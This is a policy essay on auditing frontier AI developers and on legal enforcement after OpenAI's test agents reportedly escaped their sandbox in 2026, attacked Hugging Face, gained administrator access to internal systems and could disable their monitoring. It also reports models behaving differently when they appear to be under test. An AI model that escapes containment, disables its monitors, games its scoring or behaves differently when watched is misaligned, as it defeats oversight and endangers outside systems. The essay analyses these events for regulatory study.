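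Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But Anthropic would apparently decide what counts as proprietary, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects political and commercial motives to influence the decision. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by sending an unredacted copy to a regulator, as California's recommendations would require.

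OpenAI also pledged to embed evaluators. Soon after California sued it in November, the company announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

- **Apollo Research** will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of when OpenAI intervened. It will assess whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
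- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs on models after their initial training.
- **Goodfire** will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training to help debug and align them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it discovers.

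The organisations get unusually deep access. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, saved versions of a model from different points in training and the company's monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo's task is also much closer to a risk assessment than an Illinois audit would be, because Apollo examines what a model could do and whether anyone would catch it. A company could fail on both counts while following its framework.

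But the four organisations have separate tasks, and good results on all of them wouldn't show that the company was safe overall. As ITPro describes them, none of the tasks includes checking whether models can break out of OpenAI's sandboxes or who has the authority to stop a run. These omissions are serious because the agreements follow incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. METR may partly address them if its work on monitoring includes how staff respond to alarms.

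Goodfire's role is also different from an auditor's. An organisation that helps a developer improve a model will know the model very well, but may later find it hard to criticise its own work. California's AB 1405 would bar registered auditors from evaluating their own work in audits covered by the law.

### What each level of access can establish

How much a regulator should trust an audit depends heavily on what the auditor could examine. Each level of access in the table provides some assurance but leaves some questions unanswered.

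| What the auditor can examine | What it can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer has disclosed what the law requires | Whether staff do what the documents promise |
| Internal policies, approvals and logs | Whether staff followed the framework | Whether the framework is good enough |
| The finished model, through ordinary queries | How the model behaves in the auditor's own tests | How it behaves inside the company with other tools and fewer safeguards |
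| Training data, monitoring systems and staff | Whether the company's explanations and safeguards hold up | Dangers that neither the company nor the auditor has thought of |
| All of these, continuously and on site | Whether the findings still hold as the model changes | Whether the auditor has become too close to the company |

Illinois audits will mostly be at the second level of access. OpenAI's agreements are at the fourth for particular questions, and Amodei's proposal aims for the fifth. A regulator who receives an audit report would need to know the auditor's level of access, since a finding of no serious problems means much less from an auditor who could only send the model questions.

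Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. An engineer may be able to explain in ten minutes why a connection exists, while an auditor searching the files might never realise that it matters. An audit law could therefore include a right to interview staff without their managers present. The Illinois law guarantees auditors access to materials but doesn't explicitly mention interviews.

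Continuous access helps auditors find the right people, but it also makes it easier to become friends with them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the staff for drinks and then struggle to criticise their new friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The permanent teams that supervise large banks face the same risk.

### Too few auditors and too little time

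Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. A small nonprofit could hardly match every specialist at OpenAI, and may do better by examining one question thoroughly, as the four organisations plan to do. But a developer that hires several specialist auditors still needs somebody to look for dangers that none of them was assigned to examine.

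Independence rules make it harder to recruit auditors. Many of the people who best understand a developer's systems work there or have recently left, and AB 1405 would keep some of them off the relevant audits for a year. Small audit firms may also rely heavily on one developer for income. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but it expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit, so the ban probably wouldn't cover ordinary fees.

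Auditors also have little time. The European code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days before release, while the Illinois law sets no minimum time for its annual audit. A team of five has 100 person-days in 20 business days. Reading the roughly 17,600 recorded actions from the Hugging Face attack, at two minutes each, would take about 73 eight-hour person-days. Software could do much of the sorting, but the team would have to check that it hadn't missed important entries.

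Auditors also lack a standard for rigorously auditing frontier models, according to Krywko. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 and is now updating. A regulator would therefore find it hard to tell a lenient auditor from one with an honest difference of opinion.

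### Models that adapt to the tester

A model may also behave differently during an audit. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently on the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changed. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

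This could make a model look safer when a developer's own staff test it. It doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, since people also write differently for experts. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models don't, so an auditor can't rely on reading their reasoning to find out whether they recognised the user.

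Even partial recognition could make a test much weaker. Suppose the model in the invented example escapes once in every 100 ordinary runs. If it behaved the same way in the 100 trials, it would have a 37% chance of passing, meaning that it never escaped. If it recognised nine trials in ten as tests and stayed in the sandbox each time, that chance would rise to about 90%. On average, such trials would indicate about 10 escapes in 10,000 runs, while the developer should expect about 100 in ordinary use.

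Chiodo would respond by sampling what the model does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. An auditor with access to a developer's monitoring logs could draw this sample at random from the model's normal work inside the company. Steinhardt isn't convinced by random sampling, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. He has a point about rare dangers, since an auditor who read 100 ordinary runs would probably miss behaviour that occurred once in 1,000. Auditors can look for that behaviour with deliberate tests and use the logs to check whether the model acts differently outside the tests, so they need access to both.

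## What enforcement after the Hugging Face attack has achieved

No American law required OpenAI to hire an outside auditor before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so American authorities could only respond afterwards. Their response is the best test so far of enforcement after incidents. OpenAI made large changes within weeks, but most of them before any authority could have ordered it to. California sued four months after the attack, and no court has ruled yet.

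### From the attack to the lawsuit

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint, reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and roughly 700 went on to join the attack. An independent investigation by METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

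*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Companies and outside investigators | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
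| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, moves to contain them and announces what happened | |
| August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and some training | Fifteen states tell OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama issues a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish reports | |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models on the 25th | California opens an investigation and serves a subpoena on the 30th |
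| 1 October | OpenAI ends the pause | |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four outside evaluators | California sues |

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and much more spending on intervening when a model misbehaves. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

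A regulator would have been pleased to get this much in six weeks. But outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the new controls work. On 20 September, another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox, and five days later OpenAI announced the pause in training its most capable models.

### What California has to prove

The complaint makes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids three kinds of business practice:

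- **Fraudulent practices.** The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money by believing them. It says OpenAI promised to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company never put in place the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.
- **Unfair practices.** A court may weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Testing a model's hacking ability is useful, so the state has to object to how OpenAI ran the test.
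- **Unlawful practices.** Here the state can rely on a breach of some other law. It says OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. Hacking laws usually require that somebody acted knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI is said to have ordered the attack, so the state may struggle to attribute the intrusion to the company.

The fraud claim looks the strongest, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its logs without having to work out how secure a sandbox should be. OpenAI would find it hard to defend a promise of "constant oversight" if, as it says, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

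The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Relying on potential harm could weaken the claim, because the agents got into several organisations' systems but most Californians were only at risk. NPR reports that the state cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but none of these attacks happened, and a judge may want evidence of more than possible harm.

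To get a court to order changes, California must also show that the danger continues. OpenAI can answer that it has already fixed its test environments. California's best evidence against that is later events, including the September escape and OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring.

Much may depend on what OpenAI knew before July. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment. If staff saw the signs and carried on, OpenAI's assurances look dishonest, but if nobody saw them, the company may have believed its assurances and monitored badly. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks go back almost a decade, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one.

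OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But following the same poor practices as other developers is a weak defence to a claim of deception if OpenAI told the public that its monitoring was better than that.

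### Why the state didn't rely on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the first statute, but neither of the state's claims depends on such a breach.

The most likely reason is that SB 53 doesn't fit the incident. Its reporting duty covers few incidents that don't involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The duty to follow a published framework looks like a stronger basis for a claim, since the state says OpenAI ignored one. But OpenAI could argue that it made the monitoring promise in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, not in the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. That argument is much weaker under the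 Unfair Competition Law.

California gave up a larger possible penalty by choosing the older Unfair Competition Law over SB 53. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the state is asking each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. Eighty proven violations could cost OpenAI $80 million under SB 53, but only $200,000 per defendant under the Unfair Competition Law.

General laws have nevertheless covered an incident that the specialised one could not, because the legislators who wrote SB 53 had to guess which incidents would matter and left out the first big one. The ban on deceptive business practices doesn't depend on predicting specific incidents. The argument for broad standards applies here too, except that a court applies the standard after the event instead of a supervisor applying it beforehand.

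### How the penalty compares with OpenAI's revenue

Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, so its figure is uncertain. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day. Matching one day's revenue would take about 77,000 violations at $2,500 each, or about 38,000 if the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, each had to pay for every violation.

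Everything therefore depends on what counts as one violation. The table assumes that both defendants pay the full amount.

| What the court counts | Number | Total penalty | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times OpenAI lost control of its agents | 80 | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 26 minutes |
| Actions by the attacking agents | 17,600 | $88 million | 11 hours |

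If a court counted misleading statements instead, the total penalty could be much larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The courts had counted marketing materials one by one, reaching about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. At $5,000 each, the same number would cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion, or six days' revenue. But Johnson & Johnson had marketed a product directly to doctors and patients. California would have to show that OpenAI's statements about its test environments reached the public in a similar way.

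Even a penalty of six days' revenue might not change how a company runs its tests if it expects to earn more by releasing sooner. The penalties also look small beside OpenAI's other legal problems. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing it over alleged harm to chatbot users, and Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued it over a mass shooting.

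### Whether orders and surrendered profits deter more

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The first difficulty is identifying those profits, because nobody pays OpenAI to run a hacking test. A court could count only the money the company saved by using a loose sandbox. Or it could try to include part of the profit on models that OpenAI developed faster because the sandbox was loose. That amount would be far larger but very hard to calculate.

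Surrendering a gain also deters only a developer that is sure to be caught. In the invented sandbox example, loose isolation saved the developer *G* = $10 million. Suppose a court takes back that saving and adds a penalty *P*, but the developer has only a chance *q* of ever facing the court. Ignoring any compensation to victims, it will choose strict isolation only if

*q* × (*G* + *P*) > *G*, which means *P* > *G* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

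| Chance that the developer faces a court | Penalty needed on top of the surrendered saving | Violations at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Almost nothing | 1 |
| 50% | $10 million | 2,000 |
| 20% | $40 million | 8,000 |
| 10% | $90 million | 18,000 |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, because OpenAI lost control of its agents many times and only a few of these cases became public before the state investigated. Surrendered profits and penalties therefore work best together, and the court would have to count violations generously.

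Court orders could matter more than either. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, which would protect outsiders directly, whatever OpenAI's revenue. It is less clear whether such orders would deter other developers. If the worst a court will do is order a company to build the secure test environment it should already have had, a developer loses nothing by waiting for the order and benefits from loose testing in the meantime.

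A court order deters developers if it costs them more than careful behaviour would have. For instance, a judge might delay a developer's work by forbidding certain tests until an outside expert had approved the new safeguards. In the hypothetical race between two developers, a three-month delay cost the slower one $300 million in sales, as much as the fines for 60,000 violations at $5,000 each. Delaying OpenAI's work could deter its rivals much more than fining it.

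The judge would then have to decide when the safeguards were good enough, which takes the expertise that a court was supposed not to need. Somebody would also have to check that the developer was following the order. In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement didn't prevent the attack. A committee that reviews models may never look closely at the sandbox they run in, and a court order that covers the wrong safeguards could fail in the same way.

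### The Federal Trade Commission and the European Union

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating the whole industry. An official confirmed this on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, so it isn't simply a response to the attack.

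The FTC can reach companies in every state, which makes it less likely to single out one company. But it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. The agency has announced no charges from this investigation.

The European Commission has had the strongest financial threat since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $70 billion, 3% would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But the law uses the previous year's turnover, so the maximum fine lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. If OpenAI's turnover had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $600 million, or about three days' revenue at the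 current rate of $70 billion a year.

The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, which could cost the developer more than the fine. But the attack ended three weeks before these powers took effect, and the duties they enforce may not fully cover research models that OpenAI never meant to sell. There is no public sign that the Commission has used the powers in response to the attack. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, so European officials at least have a starting point.

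### What made OpenAI change

Hugging Face's own detection work did more than any law to bring about OpenAI's response. OpenAI contained its agents and announced the attack in July, before any known subpoena or preservation demand over it. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public and its investigators had the records, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. According to the complaint, swarms of its experimental agents broke into its own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, a problem any company would want to fix even without a regulator. In August, the evidence that Astra might be Critical gave the company another reason to tighten its controls.

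Customers don't seem to have forced the changes. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in mid-August, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), and near $70 billion by the end of September if Axios is right. The two reports may not measure quite the same thing, but there is little sign that buyers left because of the attack. A developer that relied on the market to show whether containment matters would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't.

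The law's effect is harder to separate from the effect of publicity. Early in August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record of the attack, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). Alabama followed with a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Alabama Attorney General’s Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, 2026). Executives who expected to be questioned under oath had an extra reason to be careful. But OpenAI ended its September pause the day after California served its subpoena, so the subpoena evidently didn't persuade it to wait longer.

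California's lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI announced its four outside evaluators, but probably not whether it did. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the announcement came on the day of the lawsuit. But OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators in September, and agreements that give four organisations access to unreleased models take time to negotiate.

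The clearest achievement of legal pressure has been to obtain information, since it produced California's count of more than 80 incidents. Members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail", Mission Local reports. But even California got much less than it wanted, and says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with its subpoena. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case survives its early stages, the state should be able to demand internal messages and question staff, which might reveal more than all the voluntary reports.

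### An unusually favourable case

Few AI accidents will suit this kind of enforcement as well as the Hugging Face attack did. The case does well on Shavell's tests because a skilled victim traced the harm to a rich company based in the state that sued it. Investigators could work from a real attack instead of guessing what a model might do, and they didn't need a new law. OpenAI had also begun to improve its safeguards before anybody went to court.

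Even so, California took 18 weeks to sue, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra in that time, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A judgment on OpenAI's 2026 test environments could take years. California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended 19 years later, when the companies settled for $305 million. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would have to show an urgent danger before seeing most of OpenAI's records.

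California has also sued only one developer, OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, NPR reports. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so other suits may follow. It is fair to start with OpenAI because its attack was the largest known. But the complaint draws partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer, and prosecutors may then have fewer disclosures to rely on.

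Some people who wanted duties imposed earlier think the attack was avoidable. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI, which had campaigned for the bill, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent incidents like these. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, but one might well have noticed that OpenAI wasn't watching its agents as closely as it said it would in its own framework.

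The damage was small mostly by luck. The agents were looking for information about a test, and the company they attacked could detect them and keep records. If they had gone through a hospital's computers to get that information, with the same sandbox and the same lack of monitoring, patients might have died before anyone at OpenAI knew that a model had escaped.
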